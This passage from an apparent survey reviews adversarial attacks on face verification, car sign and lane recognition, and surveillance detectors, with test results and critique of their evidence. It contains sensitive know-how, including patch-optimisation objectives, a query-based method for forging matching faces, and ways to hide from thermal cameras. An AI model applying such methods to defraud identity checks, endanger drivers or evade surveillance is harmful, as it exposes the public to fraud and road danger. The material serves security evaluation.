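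The same team asked 40 people in the industry which attacks worried them. Of these, 78 per cent thought attacks with no limit on visibility, such as patches and coloured light, more harmful than faint noise, and 98 per cent thought them easier to carry out. All 40 named cheap equipment as a main factor in how threatening an attack is. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. Their greater concern about visible attacks makes sense for an unattended door or a phone app, where nobody is present to notice a patch or coloured light on a face.

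The survey is weak evidence for anything more precise. Cao and colleagues recruited the respondents anonymously on a crowd-work site and described each attack and its performance before asking for a rating. Respondents rated AdvColor the most threatening attack, but they had presumably read its laboratory figures and not the 3.2 per cent.

### A pattern that somebody enrols in advance

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called FIBA, in which an insider, such as a student, registers with the system while wearing a printed patch around the eyes. The system then matches anyone wearing the same patch to the insider. This is easier than ordinary impersonation, in which the patch has to move the attacker's embedding all the way to that of an unaltered face.

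The patch works because face models rely heavily on the eyes and nose. It covers those features and puts the same pattern in both pictures. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises the average, over many other people's faces xᵢ, of

s(xᵢ ⊕ p, v ⊕ p)

where v is the insider's face, ⊕ means pasting the patch onto a face, and s is the similarity score. An ordinary attack has v in place of v ⊕ p. This small change has a large effect on transfer. Against one research model that the attacker had never seen, the ordinary patch succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts and FIBA in 97.8 per cent.

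Chen and colleagues then ran black-box attacks on five commercial face comparison services, using a patch optimised on five public models. They first pasted the patch digitally onto 500 faces. Five volunteers then wore printed patches and each tried to match five insiders, giving 25 pairs. The tests included no liveness check, and an attack succeeded if its score exceeded the vendor's own threshold. The table gives success rates in per cent.

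| Service | Digital faces | Worn patch, insider enrolled digitally | Worn patch, insider enrolled by photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Tencent | 43 | 24 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| Face++ | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| ArcSoft | 100 | 96 | 96 |

The last two columns never differ by more than two trials, which is too small a difference to show which form of enrolment is riskier. The vendors do differ in how well they withstood the attacks, although all five claimed an accuracy above 99 per cent with fewer than 0.1 per cent false positives. Advertised accuracy therefore does not indicate how well a service will withstand an attack.

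The team also tried three access-control devices with built-in liveness checks. Wearers could adjust the patch up to three times. One device accepted all 25 attempts, another 13 and the third 5. (Chen and colleagues report the 13 as 42 per cent, but it is 52 per cent.) When the wearers added an ordinary face mask, every device accepted all 25. The vendors advertise that these devices can recognise masked people, and the mask hides most of the features that still distinguished the wearer from the insider. Testing a mask with a plain eye covering would show how much of that result depends on the patch's pattern.

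The liveness checks had little to detect because a live person stood at the camera and paper covered only a small part of the face. This attack is better stopped at enrolment. A member of staff who looked at the insider's photograph would see the patch, but few of the 73 users surveyed by Chen and colleagues recalled any supervision when they enrolled. The insider also runs a risk, because the entry log would show the insider's name each time a stranger came in. The method suits offices and universities better than banks, because banks take the reference picture from an identity document, which would have to show the patch.

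### Faces made from a single batch of scores

Vendors can look for accounts that send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, July 2025) describes an attack that avoids this pattern because no query depends on the answer to an earlier one. The attack produces a synthetic face that a face comparison service accepts as the target, even though the two look nothing alike. For example, the synthetic face can be a woman's when the target is a man.

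The attack relies on the geometry of embeddings. If every embedding has length one, they all lie on a sphere in d dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture that this sphere contains a smaller one, of k dimensions, on which nearly every point corresponds to a face with a given attribute, such as a woman's. They then take the male target's embedding and find the nearest point on the smaller sphere. For a random starting point, the squared cosine similarity between the two averages k/d. With k = 100 and d = 512,

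√(100/512) ≈ 0.44

Many face models accept pairs that score 0.34, so there will often be a woman's face that matches the man's. Finding that face is difficult when the model belongs to someone else.

To do so, the attacker generates 100 reference faces that share the attribute and asks the service to score the target against each of them. The scores show where the target lies in relation to the references. The attacker then builds a point in the same relative position using their own face model, and a generator turns that point into a picture. Some references resemble one another and would count more than once, so the attacker first corrects for the overlap:

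w = R⁻¹s

Here s is the list of 100 scores, R holds the similarity of every reference face to every other, and w gives the weight of each reference in the mixture. Filling in R takes another 10,000 scores, but only once per service, so the attacker needs 10,100 queries for the first target and 100 for each one after that.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Amazon's CompareFaces service, without a liveness check. They counted an attempt only if the new face also showed the chosen attribute. The figures are percentages for the better of two generators on two collections of photographs.

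| Attack | Threshold 0.80 (default) | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, own model only | 0 to 48 | 0 to 7 |
| Scores from the service | 86 to 94 | 5 to 14 |

On a third collection, of celebrity portraits, the attack with scores reached 92 to 99 per cent at the default threshold and 9 to 41 per cent at 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for police use. A customer who switches to the stricter threshold removes most of the risk but also rejects more genuine pairs. A transfer attack that succeeds on one collection may not succeed on another. In the top row of the table, the same method went from 48 per cent to almost zero when the photographs came from a different collection.

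Kim and colleagues also tested whole products. They made synthetic faces from their own selfies, some with a different apparent gender, and uploaded them as profile pictures to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then took each app's live verification with their real faces and received its official badge, although the attack only partly worked on Tinder. The live check did not stop them because the attacker really was present and only the profile picture was false. They do not report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that such deception is possible but not how often it works. The method could help a romance fraudster, but it would not open a victim's bank account, because the synthetic face matches the attacker and not the victim.

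The scores for this attack came from Amazon, and Bumble and Badoo are publicly known to use Amazon's face recognition. An app can hide its scores from users, but an attacker can buy scores from the supplier of the same model. The supplier could instead return only "match" or "no match". Kim and colleagues suggest that this might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. That seems doubtful, because a company can explain a decision to the person affected without selling exact scores to every customer. Kim and colleagues also trained a prototype model with a stricter threshold built in, which cut the attack's success rate by more than 80 per cent compared with two public models.

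### Red teams and the software around the model

In 2020 MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, tested a commercial face identification service with a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The team had an ordinary account, so it could send pictures and read the answers but could not see the model. It used queries to learn which identities the service recognised, built a surrogate from public data, and optimised a physical pattern on the surrogate over many simulated viewing conditions. When the team put the pattern in front of the camera, the service named the wrong person, as intended. The exercise confirms that an outsider can make the laboratory method work against a commercial service, but MITRE's account gives no number of trials or success rate and describes no liveness check.

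The British company iProov contributed a 2024 exercise to the same catalogue, this time against systems with liveness checks. Its red team attacked identity checks in mobile financial apps by injection. Software placed the target's face over the operator's in live video, and a virtual camera passed the result to the app. According to iProov, the video defeated both passive and active checks. An active check is weak against this method because the false face turns when the operator turns their head on request. The attack needs no adversarial pattern or knowledge of the face model. iProov sells defences against injection, so it benefits from such a result, and it names no product and gives no success rate.

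In 2020, researchers at the security company Trend Micro examined four access-control devices that recognise faces on the device itself. They found exposed ports and poorly protected network traffic, which an intruder could use to register a new user or become an administrator. The devices were easier to break than the models inside them, and an intruder who can register their own face does not need to fool the model with patterned glasses.

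### Two error rates and NIST's test

The researchers above each had one attack and looked for products to try it on, while official liveness tests run a fixed set of attacks against many products. These tests report two error rates defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the product accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of honest users that it rejects as attackers. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Either rate means little alone, because a product could accept no attacks simply by rejecting everybody.

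Honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so even a check that rejects few of them can turn away more honest users than attackers. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for an account and 100 of them are attackers. A check that rejects 1 per cent of honest users and accepts 7 per cent of attacks stops 93 attackers, but it also turns away 999 honest applicants. About 11 in every 12 people it rejects are honest. An operator may therefore loosen the threshold once complaints arrive.

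Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, report NIST's test of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. Each algorithm had to judge stored pictures or videos from the image alone. The collection held about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. The table shows the best result any algorithm achieved on still pictures in the impersonation task.

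| Type of attack | Attacks accepted, with 1% of honest users rejected | Honest users rejected, with 1% of attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, edges cropped out | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

The best results on different attacks came from different developers' algorithms, and only a small share of the 82 algorithms detected attacks notably well. Some of the zero error rates are also based on few pictures. The test included 207 pictures of silicone masks, so an algorithm that missed none of them could still have a true error rate of about 1.4 per cent.

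NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret, partly to discourage vendors from tuning their products to the test. The results for the named attacks alone therefore make detection look better than it was. Detection was even worse when people were trying to hide their own identity. In that task, the best algorithm missed 62 per cent of type 4 attacks when limited to rejecting 1 per cent of honest users.

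Every algorithm made more errors when cropping removed the edges of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it. The algorithms evidently used more than the face, which supports the commercial practice of requiring some background in the picture. Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, so a buyer who can afford several products may gain more from combining them than from searching for the best one.

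The test did not cover injection attacks, active checks, or devices with infrared lights or depth sensors, such as many phones and door terminals. Its results apply most directly to services that receive a picture from an ordinary camera they do not control.

### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally came closer to testing a complete identity check, although it tested each stage separately. In the matching stage, 1,632 volunteers helped evaluate 16 vendors' systems, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Each system had to match a phone selfie to the portrait on an identity document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met the department's minimum requirements and five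 met its stricter goals, while three vendors' systems rejected more than half of genuine pairs.

The most useful result for judging threats is that the median system's false match rate rose elevenfold when an impostor with an unaltered face was demographically similar to the target. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the five leading vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons and presented this as strong resistance. That is one in 5,000, twice the maximum that NIST sets for identity services in the general population. A thief with many stolen documents can exploit this without any adversarial pattern by choosing one whose owner looks like them.

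Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one system that rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of false ones. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of false ones, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document. An impostor who gets a false document with their own portrait past this check does not need to fool the face comparison.

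The liveness stage, whose results came out in March 2026, included six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the limit for rejecting honest users, but only one met the limit for accepting attacks. Among the active systems, two met the limit for honest users and three the limit for attacks. The figures for individual products in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* show how differently vendors strike the balance:

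| System | Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy (active) | 0% | 6% | not given |

The times are not quite comparable, because the active figure covers the user's whole transaction and the passive one covers only the software's run time. One system accepted no attacks but narrowly failed the test because it rejected more than the permitted 5 per cent of honest users. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies its maker as Identy. The system might still be the best choice in the table for a bank that loses a large sum on each fraudulent account.

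Expensive attacks were not always the most successful. Facephi, a vendor in the department's tests, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers printed pictures and images on screens, class B covers paper masks and replayed video, and class C covers sophisticated attacks that need special hardware and considerable investment. The vendor Aware says that its passive system blocked every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But that system was one of the 11 passive systems that accepted more attacks than the limit allowed, so the attacks it accepted must have come from the cheaper classes. This fits the view of the industry workers whom Cao and colleagues surveyed, that cheap and simple attacks deserve the most attention.

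The department published the results under code names. Vendors who did well then revealed which system was theirs, but most of those who did badly did not. A bank can therefore learn that Paravision met the limits but cannot find out whether its own supplier's system is among the 11 passive systems that failed.

Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. Applications for the document, matching and attack-detection tests open in stages, and the programme now includes sharing deepfake data. The document results suggest that this is urgent, since many systems already failed on forgeries before the department added AI-generated ones.

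### Standards for injection and the limits of fixed tests

ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover injection attacks, but a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, now does. iProov (2026) welcomes it as a way to check vendors' claims independently. iProov points out that an attacker can automate thousands of injection attempts, whereas somebody has to hold up each photograph or mask. The Department of Homeland Security also treats injection as a separate problem. When it sought software to protect live video from injection, it required proposals to differ from existing liveness products, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

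Early injection tests report perfect results, but they include few attacks, and vendors have little reason to announce tests they fail. In Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*, the vendor FaceTec announces that its product accepted none of 48 injection attacks, which included virtual cameras, phone emulators and tampering with the app's connection to the server. If those were 48 independent attempts, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who automated a thousand attempts would succeed about 60 times unless the operator blocked them.

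A more serious gap in fixed tests is that the attacker does not learn. A laboratory works through a list of photographs, masks and videos and counts the errors. Cao and colleagues instead used each verdict to choose the next colour, and Kim and colleagues used a service's scores to build a face for it. A fraudster who can install the same app at home may practise in a similar way, so a pass in a fixed test gives an upper limit on security against such a person, not an estimate. Detectors also tend to do worse in use than in tests. NIST's *GenAI*, a 2026 programme on detecting deepfakes in forensic work, reports that performance falls by 45 to 50 per cent between academic evaluation and operational use. That figure is for forensic tools, and the loss for identity checks could be smaller or larger.

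Products also change after a test. NIST collected its prototypes in January and February 2023, and developers have had almost four years to improve them. The version number that Chen and colleagues give for Alibaba's service, 20191230, suggests software from December 2019. A vendor may since have fixed the weakness that a study found, or introduced a new one in an update. Customers of a cloud service may not know when its model changes.

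## Road-sign and lane attacks tested on cars sold to the public

Anyone can rent a car and drive it past a printed pattern, so outsiders can test a car's camera system without paying for queries or knowing what model it runs. But each attempt requires driving past a physical object, and for several years researchers tested only one make or one device at a time.

### Demonstrations on single products, 2019 and 2020

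Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software from 2018. Autopilot can keep the car in its lane while the driver supervises. The team first tried to make it miss a lane line, but on a real road this worked only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. Adding a false line was much easier. Autopilot detected a few small stickers at a junction as a continuation of the lane line and steered the car into the oncoming lane.

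Both results may stem from how Tesla trained the model. The team suspected that the training data included many broken and covered lines, and a model that accepts fragments of a line may accept stickers too. To develop their patterns, the researchers broke into the car's computer, fed it altered pictures and read the lane detector's output, but the finished stickers needed no such access. In a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said that a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla did not dispute the misreading in that reply.

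In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported tests on older cars, the 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with hardware pack 1 and a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. Stickers that the team had designed to fool its own sign classifier also fooled the cars almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers until only a short strip of black tape remained. The car still read a 35 mph limit as 85, and it began to accelerate under cruise control. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) overstates the result, because the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The acceleration also depended on how the driver had switched on the cruise control.

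The tape provides little evidence about transfer attacks. Nobody had optimised it, so it exposed a weakness in how this one camera read digits. McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera, and the attack failed in very limited tests. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye and did not appear to read signs at all.

*Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, also describes attacks that needed no optimised pattern. In 2020 they showed plain pictures of people and signs to a Tesla Model X, with hardware 2.5 and hardware 3, and to the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that hardware 2.5 was Tesla's latest version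 during the first tests, and that the projections worked at night, when they were visible. In a test described in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a false sign, and the Mobileye device in a Renault Captur changed its reported speed limit from 30 to 90 km/h. The car did not speed up, because the device can only inform the driver.

In all three projects, the successful road attacks made the car detect something false. Most laboratory papers on road signs had instead claimed that an attack could hide a real sign.

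### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that claim on several production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They found only two earlier papers that had tried such printed patterns on a production car, and each had used a single model and made one attempt per test.

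The team borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four, or which result belongs to which car. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs and one could read both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had transferred between research models in the physical world. The attacks came from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three groups had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with their advice. They computed each pattern on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. With five functions, this made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and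 function, and the team drove past each altered sign three times.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and as it passes a speed limit sign. Without an attack, every car displayed every sign in all three runs.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Functions defeated, pattern from YOLOv5 | Functions defeated, pattern from Faster R-CNN |
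|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhao | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jia | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the rest never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the one car that reads both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and no attack worked on its speed-limit function. The attack with the best published transfer rate failed every time, although Jia and colleagues had reported success against an unnamed production car.

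Poor copies are probably not the main explanation, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for. But the comparison with 51.6 per cent is a little unfair to the research models, because some of the drop occurred even without a car. When Wang and colleagues tried the rebuilt stop-sign attacks on six research models they were not designed for, the attacks hid the sign in 39.1 per cent of frames on average. Jia's attack hid it in 35.7 per cent, far below its published 89.8 per cent.

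The 6.67 per cent average is the relevant figure for an attacker who alters a sign on a public road, because they cannot choose which cars pass. An attacker who wants to defeat one particular model can try all six patterns and keep the best, and one of the five functions tested was completely open to this kind of attack. Five functions are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 70 per cent.

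### Signs that the car remembers

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues tested whether cars retain a sign in memory after detecting it. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign ahead for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars responded every time as if it were still there. At that spot, the display changed to the new speed limit or stopped showing the stop sign. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any trial.

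The object trackers used in research typically keep an object in memory for at most three seconds after they stop detecting it. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position. A hiding attack therefore has to work the whole time the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose that an approach contains m such moments, and that an attack has the same chance p of success at each, independently of the others. Then

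chance of hiding the sign = pᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With ten moments and a 90 per cent chance at each, the results are

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999999999

The hiding attack works in about 35 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack in practically all of them. Even an appearing attack with a 10 per cent chance of success at each moment would work in 65 per cent of approaches. A hiding attack needs a 99 per cent chance of success at each moment to work in 90 per cent of approaches.

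Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, as it is for video frames. If each attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, both attacks would work 90 per cent of the time. But an attack that always works at nine distances and never at the tenth also has an average success rate of 90 per cent, and it never hides the sign from a car with this memory.

Wang and colleagues allowed for such differences by measuring each attack in each of six distance bands between 0 and 30 metres and multiplying the results. They used printed stop signs outdoors and averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and a range of times a car might need to register a sign. The table gives success rates in per cent. A "known model" is the one the original researchers used to compute the attack.

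| Attack | Known model, average frame | Known model, with memory | Six unseen models, average frame | Six unseen models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Zhao | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Jia | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Against a model the attackers knew, Eykholt's attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. This low rate at close range sharply lowers the overall success rate when the rates for each distance are multiplied together.

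Including memory can also reverse which of two attacks is stronger. Zhao and colleagues proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack was stronger when judged by average frames, but with memory included, it reached 12.4 per cent on unseen models, while the appearing attack reached 64.2 per cent.

An attack that makes a car misread a sign, like the speed-limit sign in McAfee's test, has to work close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or from far away if the first reading stands. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

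### Why memory is only part of the explanation

The car without this memory resisted all six patterns that the team tried on it, while 2 of 24 combinations worked on cars with memory. Both successes were against the same function, on a car that remembers signs, so the patterns must have hidden the stop sign throughout the approach. Only the manufacturers can see what these cars detect from frame to frame, so the failed patterns may have come close or had no effect. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

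The low speed of the tests probably made it harder to hide signs. The team drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof of the car park they used. At that speed, a car that can detect a sign from 30 metres has about 13 seconds to do so. If it needs one second to register the sign, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second works 25 per cent of the time. At 30 mph, the car has about two seconds and the attack works 81 per cent of the time. The formula that explains the failures therefore predicts fewer of them at ordinary road speeds.

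Three runs per combination are also few, since a pattern that works in 60 per cent of drives would still fail three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that the result could have varied many times within each drive and never did. That is a reasonable argument about repeating the same drive, but it does not cover other conditions, and they tested only on sunny afternoons within a narrow range of light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes patches of reflective material that are inconspicuous by day but disrupt sign recognition at night, when headlights strike them. Afternoon tests of ordinary printed patterns cannot rule out such an attack.

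Nobody designed the patterns for these cars, either. McAfee, by contrast, watched a car's display and kept the patterns that worked, and an attacker who owns the target car model could do the same. The 6.67 per cent is best read as the success rate of published patterns used unchanged.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car from all five listed brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

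The researchers measured success by whether a sign appeared on the display. A driver watching the road can still read the sign itself, so a hidden sign becomes dangerous only when the driver relies on the display or the car acts on it.

### False signs on production cars

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should work well on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one on two production cars from leading brands. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study. The attack uses an image generator to produce a picture resembling a logo or street art, and adjusts it until a surrogate detector identifies it as a chosen sign.

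The targets were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. The team drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either ahead of the car or off to one side. After every run they moved the car away to clear the sign from its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of runs.

The contrast with 6.67 per cent is consistent with the calculated effect of memory, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the newer pattern also transfers far better to other detectors. In digital tests, a picture that Ma and colleagues computed on YOLOv5 fooled seven other detectors between 42 and 100 per cent of the time. The older appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the detector used to create it, but at most about 20 per cent of the time on others. Researchers would have to test an equally strong hiding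 attack on the same cars to separate the two causes.

The effect of memory is clearer in night-time results. In outdoor tests after dark, the false stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8 per cent of frames. If a car that remembers signs had ten independent chances to register the false sign at that rate, it would do so at least once in more than 99 per cent of approaches.

One brief detection can put a false sign on a car's display, but an attacker who wants the car to brake needs the sign to be detected from far enough away. In a driving simulator, the new false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The older patterns never did, because the simulated car detected them only at short range, which left too little time to react.

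In a survey of 121 people by Ma and colleagues, only 21 per cent took the pictures for real signs, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine sign. But only 41 per cent thought such a picture likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find it odd. The main reason to use this method is that most people don't take the pictures for signs. A counterfeit sign would probably deceive more cars and require no machine learning, but it would also deceive drivers, who might report it.

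### Learned driving and several sensors

The manufacturers' websites and manuals for the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested mention only a camera as the source of sign readings. Some newer designs have no separate sign reader. In end-to-end driving, one network turns camera pictures into either steering and speed or a planned path. Other designs combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The following studies of these designs, all from 2025 and 2026, attacked research models rather than cars on sale.

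*UniAda* (2026) misleads three end-to-end driving models with a single faint noise pattern added to every frame. The pattern increased steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method. An attacker would have to insert the noise into the images after the camera captures them. *AD²* (2026) comes closer to measuring system-level success. It let the attacked model drive through traffic, so that each mistake changed what the camera recorded next, and counted traffic infractions and how much of the route the model completed.

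None of these results shows whether the memory effect carries over to end-to-end cars, which may keep no list of signs. If such a car's network retains a summary of earlier frames, seeing a stop sign once early on may still defeat a hiding attack. If the network uses only the last few frames, the attacker needs to hide the sign only during those frames, but a false sign has to stay convincing until the car acts. This could differ between manufacturers, or between software versions of the same car.

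Extra sensors protect against camera attacks to varying degrees. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that camera attacks on models that map the road ahead had less effect when the model also used lidar. Radar gave much less protection in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), where the weakest setting of a camera attack increased errors in estimated distance by 251 per cent and stronger settings increased them by about 391 per cent.

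The benefit is probably even smaller for road signs. Lidar can reveal that a projected pedestrian has no depth, but a strip of tape hardly changes the shape of a speed sign. How the car combines sensor data also matters. Nassi and colleagues believe that the Tesla braked for their projections because its designers chose to be cautious when only the camera detected an obstacle.

Attacks on combined sensors are also harder for an outsider to develop. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) criticises many earlier attacks for assuming full knowledge of the model or for disturbing only one sensor. Its method designs solid objects without that knowledge, but it relies on the detector's confidence scores, which a car's display does not normally show.

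A stored map would help more than another sensor. If a stop sign is already on a car's map, the car can stop for it even when a pattern covering the sign hides it from the camera. The car could also treat signs missing from the map as suspect, although it would then need a way to handle genuine temporary signs. The cars in the four-car study had no help from a map, because the team put its signs on a roof, where no map would show them. Robotaxis with detailed maps may therefore resist attacks that hide signs better than these cars did. But there is an easier way to stop a robotaxi, which protesters in San Francisco used in 2023 when they placed traffic cones on the bonnets.

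## Tests of hiding people and vehicles from cameras

A car that stores the signs it detects can defeat a hiding attack by detecting the sign once. Surveillance systems can keep records for much longer, since they track people and vehicles over time and often save the pictures. A person who wants to escape notice therefore has to defeat more than the detector.

### What a surveillance system adds to a detector

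Evading one camera usually achieves little. The tracker bridges short gaps in detection, and the next camera on the route gets a fresh chance. Suppose that a patterned jacket has an 80 per cent chance of hiding its wearer from each camera, independently of the others. The chance of passing five cameras undetected is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Cameras that run the same model tend to fail together, which would raise this figure. But the wearer passes them at different distances and angles, and patterns often lose their effect as these change. Some sites add thermal cameras, which record heat and barely pick up a printed pattern, because the ink is about as warm as the cloth around it.

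Operators can search stored recordings later with newer software, so a pattern that fools this year's detector may fail on the same footage next year. People can also watch the footage. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* describes how police search the network of Flock Safety, an American maker of number-plate readers, for people by their clothing and general description. A rare pattern makes its wearer easier to find in such a search.

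Dela Cruz and colleagues set out five stages of tests that an attack on surveillance should pass. The table's last column adds a weakness that each stage can expose.

| Stage | What the test includes | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital pictures, one model, frame-by-frame scores | The pattern fails even on a known model |
| 2 | A printed or worn pattern at short range | Ink, cloth or camera spoils the pattern |
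| 3 | Changes of distance, camera and image processing | The pattern suits one camera at one distance |
| 4 | Tracking, and success over many frames | The tracker recovers the person |
| 5 | Visible and thermal cameras together, and patterns that the wearer can switch on | The second sensor detects the person |

Most papers cover only the early stages. Of the studies already described, the one by Bagley and colleagues reached the third stage by varying the distance. The short-range tests by Yan and colleagues belong to the second stage.

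The ladder is a useful checklist, but an attack can reach a high stage without passing the lower ones. For example, a garment that fools visible and thermal detectors in single frames has reached part of stage five without being tested against a tracker. Being able to switch a pattern on makes an attack more convenient but not more reliable. The ladder also leaves out later searches and human viewers, which may matter most to someone the police are looking for.

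Some attacks target the tracker. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite PapMOT (2024), a printable patch that disrupts how a tracker links new detections to known people. The system still detects the person but may assign them a new identity. That could be enough for someone who minds being followed more than being seen, unless an investigator later connects the two tracks by clothing.

A partly successful attack can draw attention to the person trying to hide. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that operators treat disagreement between visible-light and thermal cameras as a warning sign. If the thermal camera detects a person where the visible-light camera detects nobody, the system could alert a guard.

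### A coat that fools a thermal detector

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, hid people from a thermal detector with pieces of insulation inside a coat. The insulation blocks body heat and shows up in a thermal image as dark squares, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye. The researchers built a 3D model of a clothed person and optimised the arrangement of the squares on it, so that the coat would hide the wearer from every side.

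In the main physical test, volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from one thermal camera. The researchers took 6,000 frames from the videos and ran them through YOLOv9, which they had retrained on thermal images of streets. They had designed the coat with full knowledge of this model. The table shows the percentage of people the detector missed.

| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
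|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Insulation placed at random | 38 | 27 | 23 |
| Insulation placed by optimisation | 86 | 80 | 77 |

Judging by the results for the random arrangement, insulation alone accounts for about a quarter of the indoor increase over an ordinary coat.

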